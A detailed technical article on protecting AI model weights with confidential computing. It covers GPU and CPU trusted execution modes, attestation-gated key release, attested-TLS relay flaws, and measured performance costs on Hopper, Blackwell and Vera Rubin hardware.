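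Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to a whole rack, with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors. Each GPU has up to 288 GB of memory, for a total of nearly 21 TB. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 2 TB, which is too large for eight H100s but would fit in the rack many times over. NVIDIA says that the rack encrypts traffic between GPUs, between processors and GPUs, and to other devices. It doesn't list GPU memory as encrypted, so an owner should assume that this memory is isolated but not encrypted until NVIDIA confirms otherwise.

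| | Hopper (H100, H200) | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | HGX servers with B200 or B300 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one protected environment | 1, or 8 in Protected PCIe mode | 1 (August 2025) | Up to 8 | 72 |
| Traffic between GPUs | Not encrypted | Does not apply with one GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Isolated | Encrypted | No encryption claimed | No encryption claimed |
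| Processor | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA Vera |
| Availability | General release in 2024 | Supported since August 2025; in preview at Google Cloud in June 2026 | Single-GPU mode generally available since August 2025; eight-GPU mode since added | In clouds since October 2026 |

The rack is new. Patrizio's *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (2026) reported on 1 October that the cloud company CoreWeave was offering it. ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026) gave November as the date for Google Cloud's version in Europe, and Buck's *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (2026) announced Amazon's version on 1 December. A cloud provider can rent out the hardware without offering its confidential mode, so a model owner has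 to ask each provider whether that mode is available.

Vera is an Arm-based processor, so neither TDX nor SEV-SNP applies to it. An owner moving from Blackwell servers to the rack will have to learn a third type of CVM and write a new policy for releasing its key.

Support for confidential computing is less clear in the previous generation of racks, which combine Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace processor. NVIDIA's table comparing the two processors lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for Vera. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, someone asked whether all Grace Blackwell chips lacked the feature and was told that only the small GB10 did. NVIDIA's own table is better evidence than a one-line forum answer. The GPUs in such a rack may well have the necessary circuits, but without a CVM on the processor,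 the weights would be exposed before they reached the GPUs.

### What TDX Connect and SEV-TIO change

Bounce buffers are needed because the processor treats every device as untrusted. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO, which both follow an industry standard called TDISP, let a CVM trust a particular device. The GPU first proves its identity and firmware version. The processor and GPU then encrypt the PCIe connection in hardware, and the GPU can read and write the CVM's private memory directly.

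When the hardware encrypts the whole connection, the software saves time because it no longer has to encrypt each transfer and copy it through a bounce buffer. Programmers also no longer have to decide which pieces of data need encrypting, which removes a source of mistakes. Gu and colleagues found several pieces that needed encrypting but that NVIDIA's software had left readable when using bounce buffers.

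In exchange, the CVM has to trust the GPU more. With a bounce buffer, a GPU running compromised firmware can read only what the CVM sends it. Once the CVM gives the GPU access to its private memory, the same firmware might also reach the owner's data key or a customer's documents there. This makes little difference for model weights, because the GPU receives all of them anyway.

Every part of the server has to support the new method. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that this includes any PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU. Support was still incomplete in early 2026. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's driver used only bounce buffers on Hopper and Blackwell. Linux had just added its first code for encrypting PCIe connections and authenticating devices, in version 6.19. NVIDIA lists TDISP and encrypted PCIe among the features of the Vera Rubin rack. An older server may not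 use TDX Connect or SEV-TIO with its GPU, even if its processor is advertised with one of them.

### Amazon's, Google's and AMD's chips

Large developers also run models on hardware for which this chain of protection may not exist.

On Amazon's Trainium chips, AWS's Nitro system protects the model by restricting AWS staff's access. A model owner using Trainium therefore has to trust AWS both to build the protection and to run the machines, whereas on an Intel or AMD machine the protection comes from a chipmaker that doesn't run the data centre.

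Lugani and Narjala's June 2026 overview of Google's confidential products covers Intel and AMD processors and NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, but not TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and operates itself. It also describes how Google hosts part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests from Apple devices. Apple's requirements are unusually strict, and the system combines TDX with NVIDIA's confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs, Google's own security chip and open-source host software. This combination is meant to protect users' data, but it would also protect a model. A model owner who wants to use TPUs would need Google to document equivalent protection for them.

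AMD makes both processors and GPUs, but SEV-SNP protects only a CVM's memory on an AMD processor, not weights once they are in an AMD GPU. SEV-TIO can connect the CVM to the GPU only if the GPU also supports it. An owner should ask AMD for documentation of the exact GPU model's confidential mode, including how the GPU proves its identity and what isolates its memory.

A developer that serves the same model on several types of chip is only as safe as the weakest of them. If it runs 90% of its service on confidential Blackwell servers and the rest on chips without an equivalent mode, a thief will target the other 10%, because the weights are the same. Protecting the 90% still reduces the number of machines and people that could leak the model, but the developer can't claim that hardware keeps the weights from its cloud providers. It can run its best model only on protected hardware and accept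 having less capacity. It can also keep the unprotected machines in buildings it controls and reserve the confidential ones for sites run by others, which is probably the better use of scarce equipment.

### What the owner still has to trust

The trusted computing base is everything that could expose the weights if it failed. For a CVM with an NVIDIA GPU, it includes:

- the Intel or AMD processor, with its microcode and the keys built into it
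- the firmware of AMD's security processor, or Intel's TDX Module and the programs that load it and sign its attestation
- the NVIDIA GPU, the key fused into it and the firmware of its internal processors
- on Hopper servers in Protected PCIe mode, the switches and the unencrypted connections between GPUs
- the operating system inside the CVM, NVIDIA's drivers and its CUDA software, which programs use to run calculations on the GPU
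- the loading program and the inference server
- whoever has physical access to the machine, who must not tamper with the chips or their connections.

The hypervisor, the host's operating system, the storage and the network no longer have to be trusted, and neither do the administrators who run them remotely. This improves security because those parts are large and many people can change them. But the trusted software that remains is also large. The driver's control channel to the GPU alone has 1,588 types of command. A flaw in the CVM's kernel or the inference server would expose the weights without any attack on the hardware. AMD's chips can run a small security module at a higher privilege level than the kernel. This module can protect a few keys from a compromised kernel, but it can't protect the weights, because the inference server that uses the weights runs under that kernel.

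Outsiders can check only some of this. Intel publishes the source code of the TDX Module, though customers have to trust that the signed version matches it. NVIDIA publishes its kernel drivers, but most of what implements confidential mode is closed. Gu and colleagues had to work out the design by watching messages between the parts and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents. They couldn't establish the exact order in which the GPU's internal processors start or which one sets up confidential mode. NVIDIA staff named one processor in a talk, but the patents describe a different one in that role.

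In the parts they could examine, the researchers found that the software encrypted message contents but often left the surrounding information readable. The queue for commands to the GPU's control processor has unencrypted headers, and the first entry in its address table contains its own address, so an attacker can find the table by scanning memory. The host can then follow what the driver is doing. It may also be able to alter the queue's pointers, which would make the GPU skip or repeat a command. Some signals that report the end of a task had no protection. None of this revealed any weights. The researchers tested one H100 with two driver versions and reported their findings to NVIDIA.

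For a model owner, the most important gap in the study is the route the weights take to the GPU. NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software encrypts the weights and sends them. Gu and colleagues could see which keys CUDA requested, but not everything it did with them, and they marked the security of this route as unknown. They call their account of how CUDA transfers weights "reasoned speculation". The account is sensible and nothing in it suggests a leak, but the owner has to trust NVIDIA on this part.

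## Proving the machine is genuine before releasing the key

A model owner has to decide whether to send its data key to a server it can't inspect. All the evidence comes over the hospital's network, from a machine the hospital controls. The owner can rely on this evidence only because the chips sign it with private keys that the hospital can't ordinarily extract. A valid signature isn't enough, though, because a genuine chip will also sign a truthful report about a program that steals weights.

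### The exchange, step by step

Products differ in the details, but a careful exchange for a CVM with GPUs goes like this:

1. A small program in the CVM contacts the owner's key-release service, which answers with a *challenge*, a random number it uses only once.
2. The CVM creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in protected memory, can decrypt it. The CVM hashes the public key and the challenge together.
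3. The processor puts this hash into a free field of its attestation report, next to the software measurement, the firmware versions and the debug setting. It then signs the whole report.
4. Each GPU signs its own report, which covers its firmware and whether confidential mode is on.
5. The CVM sends the reports and its public key to a program called the *verifier*, which checks every signature and looks for revoked certificates.
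6. The verifier hashes the public key and the challenge itself and compares the result with the hash in the report. It also compares the measurements with *reference values*, the hashes that the owner recorded when it built the approved software.
7. If everything satisfies the owner's policy, the key-release service encrypts the data key with the CVM's public key and sends it. The hospital can record this message, but only the CVM can decrypt it.

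In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina describe how Cocos AI, a platform for shared computing in CVMs, carries out the first steps. The challenge is 64 random bytes, and the hash function is SHA3-512, whose output is also 64 bytes. For an AMD processor, the verifier follows a chain of three certificates. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the key of that particular chip.

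*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's processors sign a report in two stages. The processor first attaches an authentication code to the report. A separate Intel program called the quoting enclave then checks the code and signs a version that outsiders can verify. The hypervisor carries the report from the processor to the enclave, but the enclave's check would detect any change.

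The processor's report doesn't automatically cover the GPUs. Chantasantitam and colleagues built a system from an Intel processor and an H100 GPU in which the processor also signs the GPU's evidence. This makes it harder to combine a processor report from one server with a GPU report from another.

Leaving out any of the checks gives the hospital a way in:

| Missing check | What the hospital could do |
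|---|---|
| Fresh challenge | Reuse an old report, if it also has the matching private key |
| Signatures and certificates | Write a false report on an ordinary computer |
| Revocation | Use a chip whose signing key has leaked |
| Minimum firmware version | Install old firmware with a known security flaw |
| Software measurement | Start a genuine CVM with a program that copies the weights |
| GPU report | Attach a GPU with confidential mode off and read its memory |
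| Public key in the processor's report | Substitute its own public key and decrypt the data key |

*PRA-TLS* (2026) calls the reuse of old evidence a replay attack. Replaying a report that contains a public key is usually pointless, because the matching private key disappeared when the old CVM stopped. But if the hospital once extracted that private key and no fresh challenge is required, it could present the same report for years and collect the data key to every later release that accepts the same software.

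### A release policy and two machines

The AI company's policy for the hospital might be to release the key to version 1.1 of the model only if:

- the server has a genuine AMD processor running SEV-SNP, with firmware at least as new as the October 2026 version
- the hash of the CVM's image begins with 7c1e
- the hash of the serving container, which holds the inference server, begins with 4fa2, and the container starts with the approved settings
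- debugging is off on the processor and the GPUs
- the server has eight GPUs, each with its own valid report and with confidential mode on
- the hospital's licence is still valid.

The debug condition matters because the owner of an SEV-SNP machine can start a CVM in a mode that lets the hypervisor read its memory. The number of GPUs matters because the approved software spreads the model over all eight. The verifier has to check that the eight reports come from eight different GPUs. Otherwise someone could submit the same genuine report eight times while seven unprotected GPUs received most of the weights.

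Suppose two of the hospital's servers request the key. The first runs exactly the software the company shipped. On the second, an administrator has added a few lines of code that make the inference server write the decrypted weights to disk.

| Condition | Correct machine | Changed serving container |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine processor, recent firmware | Pass | Pass |
| CVM image | 7c1e: pass | 7c1e: pass |
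| Serving container and settings | 4fa2: pass | 9b03: fail |
| Debugging off | Pass | Pass |
| Eight GPUs in confidential mode | Pass | Pass |
| Valid licence | Pass | Pass |
| Result | Key released | No key |

The second server would also fail if the administrator had only installed a security update. A hash shows that a file has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. The owner therefore has to approve each update and add its hash to the policy before the hospital installs it. The owner also has to remove the hashes of old versions with known flaws, or the hospital could go back to one of them.

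Keeping these lists current is tedious, and the tools for it are poor. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, by someone who has deployed such measurements at scale more than once, says that nearly every server can produce the measurements but the infrastructure to verify them is missing.

The policy can catch the changed container only if something measures it. A launch measurement covers what the CVM loads at start-up, and on Kubernetes a container may start hours later. Confidential AI ran into this problem because each of its CVMs holds a whole Kubernetes node, which can run many groups of containers, called pods. Two pods on one node produced the same attestation while running different programs, so either could have fetched the other's key. The company had to create a separate identity for each workload, which was difficult partly because the containers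 that fetch a key start before the container the policy is meant to check. Owners can avoid the problem by building the inference server into the CVM's image, as NVIDIA's virtual-machine blueprint does, so that any change to the server alters the launch measurement.

### Who runs the verifier

Whoever controls the verifier can give away the key without breaking any hardware. If the hospital ran the verifier for its own servers, its administrator could add the changed machine's measurement, 9b03, to the reference values, and that machine would pass.

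The same problem arises when a cloud provider runs the machines, the verifier and the key store. The provider could approve any machine it liked. It has strong commercial reasons not to, and it may divide the work so that no employee could do this alone. But the owner still has to rely on the provider's staff and internal rules, and confidential computing was supposed to make that unnecessary.

| Service | Who signs the processor's evidence | Who runs the verifier | Who stores the key | GPU check |
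|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential Containers with Trustee | An AMD or Intel chip | Whoever installs Trustee | A key store chosen by whoever installs Trustee | Yes, if the policy requires it |
| Fortanix | An AMD or Intel chip | Fortanix's software | Fortanix's security module | Yes, combined with the processor check |
| Azure Secure Key Release | An AMD or Intel chip | Microsoft | Microsoft | Owner should confirm that the key policy includes it |
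| AWS KMS with Nitro Enclaves | AWS | AWS | AWS | None, because these enclaves can't use GPUs |
| Google Confidential Space | An AMD or Intel chip | Google, by default | Usually Google | Owner should confirm that the key policy includes it |

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs Kubernetes pods inside CVMs, and Trustee is its key-release software. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the key-release process. An agent in the CVM sends its evidence to a key broker, which passes it to an attestation service. That service can forward evidence from specialised hardware to an online checker run by NVIDIA or Intel. If the evidence passes, the broker gives the agent a token, which the agent uses to request the key.

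A model owner can run Trustee on its own premises, so that neither the customer nor the cloud provider decides whether to release the key. Using NVIDIA's online checker requires little extra trust, since the owner already depends on NVIDIA's chips. But a machine can't get a new key when that checker is unreachable, so an isolated site needs a local checker.

*Securing Enterprise Applications and AI Pipelines with Attestation Gated Secure Key Release* (Gururaj, 2025) explains that Fortanix's Confidential Computing Manager checks the processor's attestation report through AMD's, Intel's or Microsoft's services and the GPU's report through NVIDIA's. It combines the results in a single certificate. The confidential virtual machine then obtains a short-lived certificate tied to that evidence and presents it to Fortanix's key store, which releases the key.

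This is convenient for the owner, who gets one answer about the whole machine. But as Gururaj describes it, the key store checks who issued the certificate and doesn't repeat the hardware checks. Anyone who took over the certificate issuer could approve fake machines. A machine compromised just after the check could also keep using its certificate until it expires, so owners should ask how long the certificates last.

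On Azure, the owner attaches a release policy to a key in Microsoft's key vault. Microsoft's attestation service checks the CVM and issues a signed token. If the token satisfies the policy, the vault releases the key, encrypted so that only that CVM can read it.

Google Confidential Space runs a single container in a CVM, on a Google-supplied operating system image. Google's attestation service issues a token that includes the container's hash, and the owner's policy determines which containers may use the key. The changed serving container would fail this check, and the owner would not need extra measuring software to detect the change.

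An AWS Nitro Enclave is an isolated virtual machine with no disk or network connection of its own. The Nitro system signs the enclave's measurements, and AWS KMS compares them with the key's policy before returning the data key, encrypted to the enclave's public key. Because a Nitro Enclave has no GPU, it can't run a large model at a useful speed. AWS also offers attestation for whole virtual machines, including ones with GPUs, through a virtual security chip called NitroTPM.

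An owner on Azure or Google Cloud can reduce its dependence on the provider by sending the chip's original report to an outside verifier and keeping the key elsewhere. This helps less on AWS Nitro, because AWS signs the evidence itself and an outside verifier can only confirm that signature.

If an owner trusts its cloud provider but not the customer renting the machines, the provider's own service may be good enough, as long as the owner controls the account that holds the key. None of the three cloud services suits the hospital's own servers, so the AI company would need Trustee or Fortanix for those.

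### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Each of these services has its own way of writing a release policy. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest, which lets developers state where and when a model's weights may be decrypted. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the standard came with a preview specification, software for Python programmers and 91 test cases.

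The exchange is close to the one described above, and the developer can withdraw access later.

OPAQUE's Imran Siddique told Pogorelec that existing products protect the customer from the model, whereas "WCM protects the model from the customer". Fortanix already sold a product that protected models from customers. The manifest's advantage is that anyone can read its specification and write software for it.

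The public demonstration provides little evidence of security. It runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests also use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them shows that the program follows its own rules, but not that it would recognise a real H100. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. A developer considering the standard should ask for those results and repeat the test on its own hardware.

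On 19 October the project published two security advisories for flaws that Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, found. Both scored 5.9 out of 10 for severity. Such flaws are normal in new security software, but they are a reason not to trust it with a valuable model yet. OPAQUE also acknowledges that no broker can tell a genuine signature from one made with a key stolen from a chip. Researchers have managed to steal such keys.

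### When the connection leads to another machine

So far the owner has been checking the machine. The hospital's staff may also want to check it before they send patient records to the model. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) calls this two-way arrangement mutual attestation.

Many systems check the machine using *attested TLS*. TLS, the protocol that protects connections to secure websites, begins with a handshake in which the two computers agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity. Attested TLS adds the hardware's evidence to the handshake, so that a client can check the server's software while it connects. A key-release service can use this method to send a key. In 2026, Sardar and several groups of co-authors showed that an attacker may be able to receive the data even when the evidence is genuine.

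An ordinary website's certificate belongs to a particular name, such as the hospital's web address. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that attested TLS protocols check the software but not which server is running it. An attacker who controls the network can therefore divert a connection to any machine that runs the same software in a trusted execution environment. This gains the attacker little if that machine is secure, but an attacker who has broken into one such machine, anywhere in the world, could use it to receive data meant for all the others.

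In a relay attack, the attacker stays between the client and the genuine server:

1. The client sends its challenge, and the attacker passes it on.
2. The genuine server returns a valid report, which the attacker forwards to the client.
3. The client accepts the report, but completes the handshake with the attacker and sends its secrets there.

If the report contains only the challenge, the attacker needs nothing more. If it also contains the server's public key, the attacker must first steal the matching private key from the server. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry for this flaw in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists physical access and side channels among the ways to get the private key.

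In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. The table groups their results by what the attestation report contains. An "early exporter" is a value computed from the client's opening message.

| Contents of the report | Tied to the shared secret | Tied to the handshake key | Tied to the key that encrypts the data |
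|---|---|---|---|
| A client's random number, the server's public key, or the challenge with the public key | No | No | No |
| An early exporter, alone or with other values | Yes | No | No |
| The researchers' proposed replacement | Yes | Yes | No |

None of them ties the evidence to the most important key, because that key depends on the last message the server sends in the handshake, and the server has to send its evidence before that message.

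The official record names only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. According to Sardar and colleagues, the same weakness affected Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's Private Processing, and a demonstration by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) linked the CVE to Contrast and to Meta's system, which WhatsApp uses, but did not mention Cocos AI. Miladinovic and colleagues point out that the security firm Trail of Bits had audited Meta's system and missed the relay attack. That audit did not use formal methods such as ProVerif.

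By 26 November, most of the affected projects had changed course. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) report in *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* that Cocos AI had moved to a different method, the consortium had archived its demonstration, and a proposed internet standard had been withdrawn. They still consider Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. Contrast has an optional workaround based on a list of hardware identifiers, but its users must trust Edgeless Systems to supply the right ones. This assessment comes from the people who found the flaws and isn't the position of the internet standards body where they posted it.

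They also count 20 published CVEs, 14 of them rated critical, in systems that put attestation in the handshake. Some of these come from mistakes in other areas, such as key storage and access control, so the count overstates the problem with the handshake itself.

The flaw is more serious the easier it is to steal the server's private key. Miladinovic and colleagues, who work on Cocos AI, stress that an attacker must first defeat the hardware's isolation. Sardar and colleagues answer that the key could also leak through a software bug, or because something outside the protected environment supplied it.

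A relay adds little danger for the weights on the hospital's own server, because anyone who could extract the CVM's temporary key could probably also extract the data key or the weights. A relay is more dangerous for a service that runs on thousands of machines, because one weak machine can endanger them all. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines, so that an attacker can't divert a connection to hardware in someone else's building.

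Sardar's group prefers to fix this by finishing the handshake first and exchanging the evidence afterwards, when both sides already have the key that encrypts their data. They believe this can tie the evidence to that key, though it adds one more round of messages. It also lets the client repeat the check during a long connection. Cocos AI moved to this approach in version 0.9.0. The replacement in the table keeps the evidence inside the handshake and changes the message in which the server proves that it has its private key, but it gives weaker protection.

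Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, recommends checking each machine before opening any connection, giving approved machines a shared secret, and using that secret to set up the connection. Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells a product that works this way. The approach stops an attacker who has only a copy of someone else's evidence. But a genuine machine that an attacker has secretly broken into can still pass the check and receive the secret, so Van Lare is wrong to say that diversion becomes impossible. The owner can reduce this risk by listing the individual chips it will accept, since AMD's report includes a chip identifier, but that won't help if the hospital breaks into a chip on the list.

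## Measuring the cost in speed and money

After a machine passes attestation and receives its key, confidential computing reduces the number of answers each GPU produces per hour. Some cloud providers also charge more for a confidential machine. Published figures for the slowdown range from about 1% to 40%. Much of that variation comes from the software that serves the model, which the model's owner can change.

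### One server with the protection on and off

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on one server with confidential computing on and then off. The server had Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs, and both runs used the same disks and GPUs. They rebooted between runs because earlier tests could leave a GPU in an odd state. One early run without a reboot showed a 16% performance loss on a workload that actually loses 2%.

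Both authors work at Confidential AI, which sells confidential inference, so low figures help their employer. They do publish their bad results next to the good ones.

| Workload | GPUs | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a model with 229 billion weights, patched software | 8 | About 3% of throughput |
| The same model | 4 | About 1.5% |
| Serving a model with 72 billion weights, patched software | 1 | Under 1% for most prompts |
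| Serving a model with 8 billion weights, unpatched software | 1 | 34% to 39% |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | 8 | Steps take 10% to 13% longer |

The largest model, MiniMax-M2.7, is the same size as the 115 GB package in the earlier examples.

GPU calculations run at nearly full speed in every case. The GPUs draw no extra power, and confidential mode reserves only 700 MB of the 183 GB of usable memory on each B200. The slowdown comes from communication between the CPU and a GPU or between GPUs.

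### Commands and copies between processor and GPU

A language model writes one token at a time for each user. For every token, the CPU sends the GPU a series of commands, each of which starts one calculation. Sending a command normally takes 3.45 microseconds, but it takes 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode because the command travels over an encrypted channel.

That adds up quickly. Asad and Grunseid served Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to eight users at once with vLLM, a widely used inference server:

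1. Without protection, the GPU produced 1,772 tokens a second. Each step gives all eight users one token, so a step took 4.51 milliseconds.
2. Each step needs about 185 commands. At slightly over 12 microseconds each, confidential mode adds 2.28 milliseconds.
3. The step now takes 6.79 milliseconds and the speed falls to 1,179 tokens a second, a loss of 33%.

A *CUDA graph* is a recorded sequence of GPU commands that the processor can start with a single command. In a test program with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode increased the step time from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. With the whole step recorded in one graph, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. Real inference servers can't always record everything. vLLM, for example, breaks the recording at every attention layer, so it still sent 185 commands.

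Twelve microseconds is best read as a minimum. The test program's extra 3.7 milliseconds come to about 20 microseconds per command, and Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds on a machine with all eight GPUs in one protected environment.

The added time per step stays roughly the same regardless of how many users the server is handling, so it matters less when each step does more work. If a step takes 15 milliseconds because the server is answering a large batch of requests, the added 2.28 milliseconds reduces speed by 13% instead of 33%.

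The worst losses came from copying new tokens from the GPU back to the processor, which happens after each step. SGLang, another common inference server, normally prepares the next step during this copy. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program until it finishes, leaving the GPU idle. With 64 requests in progress, Qwen3-8B's throughput fell 39%, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second, and the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%.

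Asad and Grunseid fixed this by moving the copy to a separate thread. On one GPU, the time per token dropped from 8.68 milliseconds back to 5.63, the same as without protection. On the patched software, a model with 72 billion weights showed no measurable loss with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 256. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. As of June 2026, the standard releases of these inference servers didn't include the change, so an owner who installs one without the patch may still see the 39% loss.

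In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) of Phala, another confidential computing company, found the same bottleneck on B300 GPUs but explain it differently. In their tests, sending commands added little delay. They attribute the slowdown to small copies from the processor to the GPU: 1,138 of these took 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32, which accounts for nearly all the lost time. They estimate the fixed time to start a transfer at about 330 microseconds, while Asad and Grunseid measured 3 to 6 microseconds. Both pairs had to infer the cause largely from measurements on the processor's side, because confidential mode disables NVIDIA's detailed profiling tools. I can't tell which account is right, and both may be, for different versions of the software.

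The two studies agree that the serving program should not rely on copies overlapping with other work. Yin and Wang addressed this by turning off asynchronous scheduling in vLLM, which raised the speed of a 27-billion-weight model on the protected machine from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second. That is still 9% slower than the unprotected machine, which reached 4,522 with asynchronous scheduling on. Yin and Wang say that almost none of the remaining gap comes from confidential computing, but they compare the protected machine with an unprotected one that also had asynchronous scheduling off, which reached only 4,153.

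### Encrypted traffic between GPUs

*Tensor parallelism* splits the calculations in each layer of a model across several GPUs, which must add up their partial results before the next layer can start. Blackwell servers encrypt this traffic in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found that plain copies between GPUs were 11% to 18% slower with encryption. They report a 10% loss in speed for the adding-up operation, but their measurements of 185 GB per second without encryption and 156 with it give a loss of 16%. Short messages slow down more, taking 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

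A drop in bandwidth slows the model as a whole by a much smaller percentage, because GPUs spend only part of their time exchanging data. If they spend a fifth of their time on it, a 16% drop in bandwidth makes that fifth about 19% longer and the whole job about 4% longer.

Bigger batches don't remove this loss, because they also create more traffic. MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs had no measurable loss with one to eight requests in progress, but the loss rose to 5.4% at 64 requests and stayed there at 128.

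The length of the answers matters more. The model reads a prompt by processing all its tokens together, so the GPUs exchange a great deal of data at once and have to wait for it. Each new token of the answer then needs only a small exchange. A long answer spreads the cost of reading the prompt over more tokens:

| Length of answer, after a 1,024-token prompt | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
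| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% |

The last figure makes the cost look too low. Asad and Grunseid tested the same combination in another single run and got 4.8%, then in two sets of five runs and got 2.8% and 3.6%. About 3% is a better estimate. A service that writes long reports would be near this end of the table, while one that reads a contract and answers "yes" or "no" would be at the other end or beyond it.

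Using fewer GPUs per copy of the model also helps. On four B200s instead of eight, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 1.5% of its speed to confidential mode and still ran at 94% of the eight-GPU speed. An owner with eight GPUs could run two four-GPU copies, which should produce about 4,840 tokens a second in confidential mode with 64 requests in progress, compared with 3,943 for a single eight-GPU copy. That 23% gain is far larger than any slowdown from encryption, though much of it would also be available on an unprotected server.

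Mixture-of-experts models can avoid adding up partial attention results across GPUs if each GPU holds different experts and handles the attention calculations for its own requests. Qwen3.5-397B, arranged this way, lost 11.1% with 4,000-token prompts but only 1.9% with 32,000-token prompts. With MiniMax-M2.7, whose attention was split across two GPUs, the loss instead rose from 9.0% to 14.5% with the longer prompts.

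These are different models, so their results aren't directly comparable. In another test, MiniMax-M2.7 lost no speed with 32,000-token prompts, even though tensor parallelism split it across all eight GPUs. The answers in that test were eight times as long, which may explain the result, but the test was run only once. An owner who expects customers to submit long documents should include them in testing.

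GPUs exchange more data during training than during serving. With protection on, a training step for a 41-billion-weight model took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, and a step for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size took 2.40 seconds instead of 2.16. The headline range of 10% to 13% excludes the result for 8-bit numbers, which are meant to speed up training. With them, the step went from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds, an increase of 24%.

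Other ways of training can slow down far more. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured training on four GPUs that each held a full copy of the model and had to keep exchanging corrections to it. With the protection on, training steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL, because the GPUs were sending many small messages and had to encrypt and check each one. Bundling them into larger messages cut the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to about 3 times.

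### Why the published figures disagree

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. Its table for Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server covers fourteen combinations of prompt length and number of requests. The losses range from 1.0% to 7.5% and average 3.9%, and only two are 2% or less. For planning, 4% is a fairer reading of this test than 2%. NVIDIA used SGLang with the patches that stop the program from waiting for copies. It lists the delay before the first token among its measurements but gives no figures for it.

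Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they calculate the slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B, but it divides the difference by the slower, confidential speed. Dividing by the normal speed, as the other studies do, gives losses of 15.0% and 17.5%.

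*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) appears to do the same. It reports an overhead of 35% to 63% for an 8-billion-weight model on an H200. At the low end, the 35% is the increase in the time between tokens. Converted to throughput loss, the range is roughly 26% to 39%. The tests used an inference server from early 2025 and batches of 1 to 64 requests, and the loss shrank as the batches grew.

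The loss also depends on how busy the GPU is. In Yin and Wang's tests, a B300 that received little more than one request a second lost only 1.1% because it had spare capacity. Under full load with vLLM's default scheduling, the same type of GPU lost 13% to 28%, depending on the model.

A faster GPU can lose a larger percentage of its performance. The same workload lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on a B300. The B300 finishes its calculations sooner, but delays in getting data to it stay about the same, so they take up a larger share of the total time. The next generation of GPUs may not solve the problem unless the connection improves too.

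The two studies of single H100s are harder to reconcile. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured losses of 4.4% to 7.5% with Llama 2 7B on Azure, while Wang and colleagues found losses of 15.0% and 17.5% on Google Cloud. The studies used different models, processors and test methods. Wang and colleagues didn't record what the GPU was waiting for, so their result doesn't show which of these differences caused the gap.

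The study shows that a small loss in capacity can cause long waits during busy periods. In confidential mode, Qwen3-30B reached its limit of 0.84 requests a second with 32 requests in progress. Without protection, its throughput rose until 40 requests were in progress, reaching 1.01 requests a second. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode, compared with 2.9 seconds without protection.

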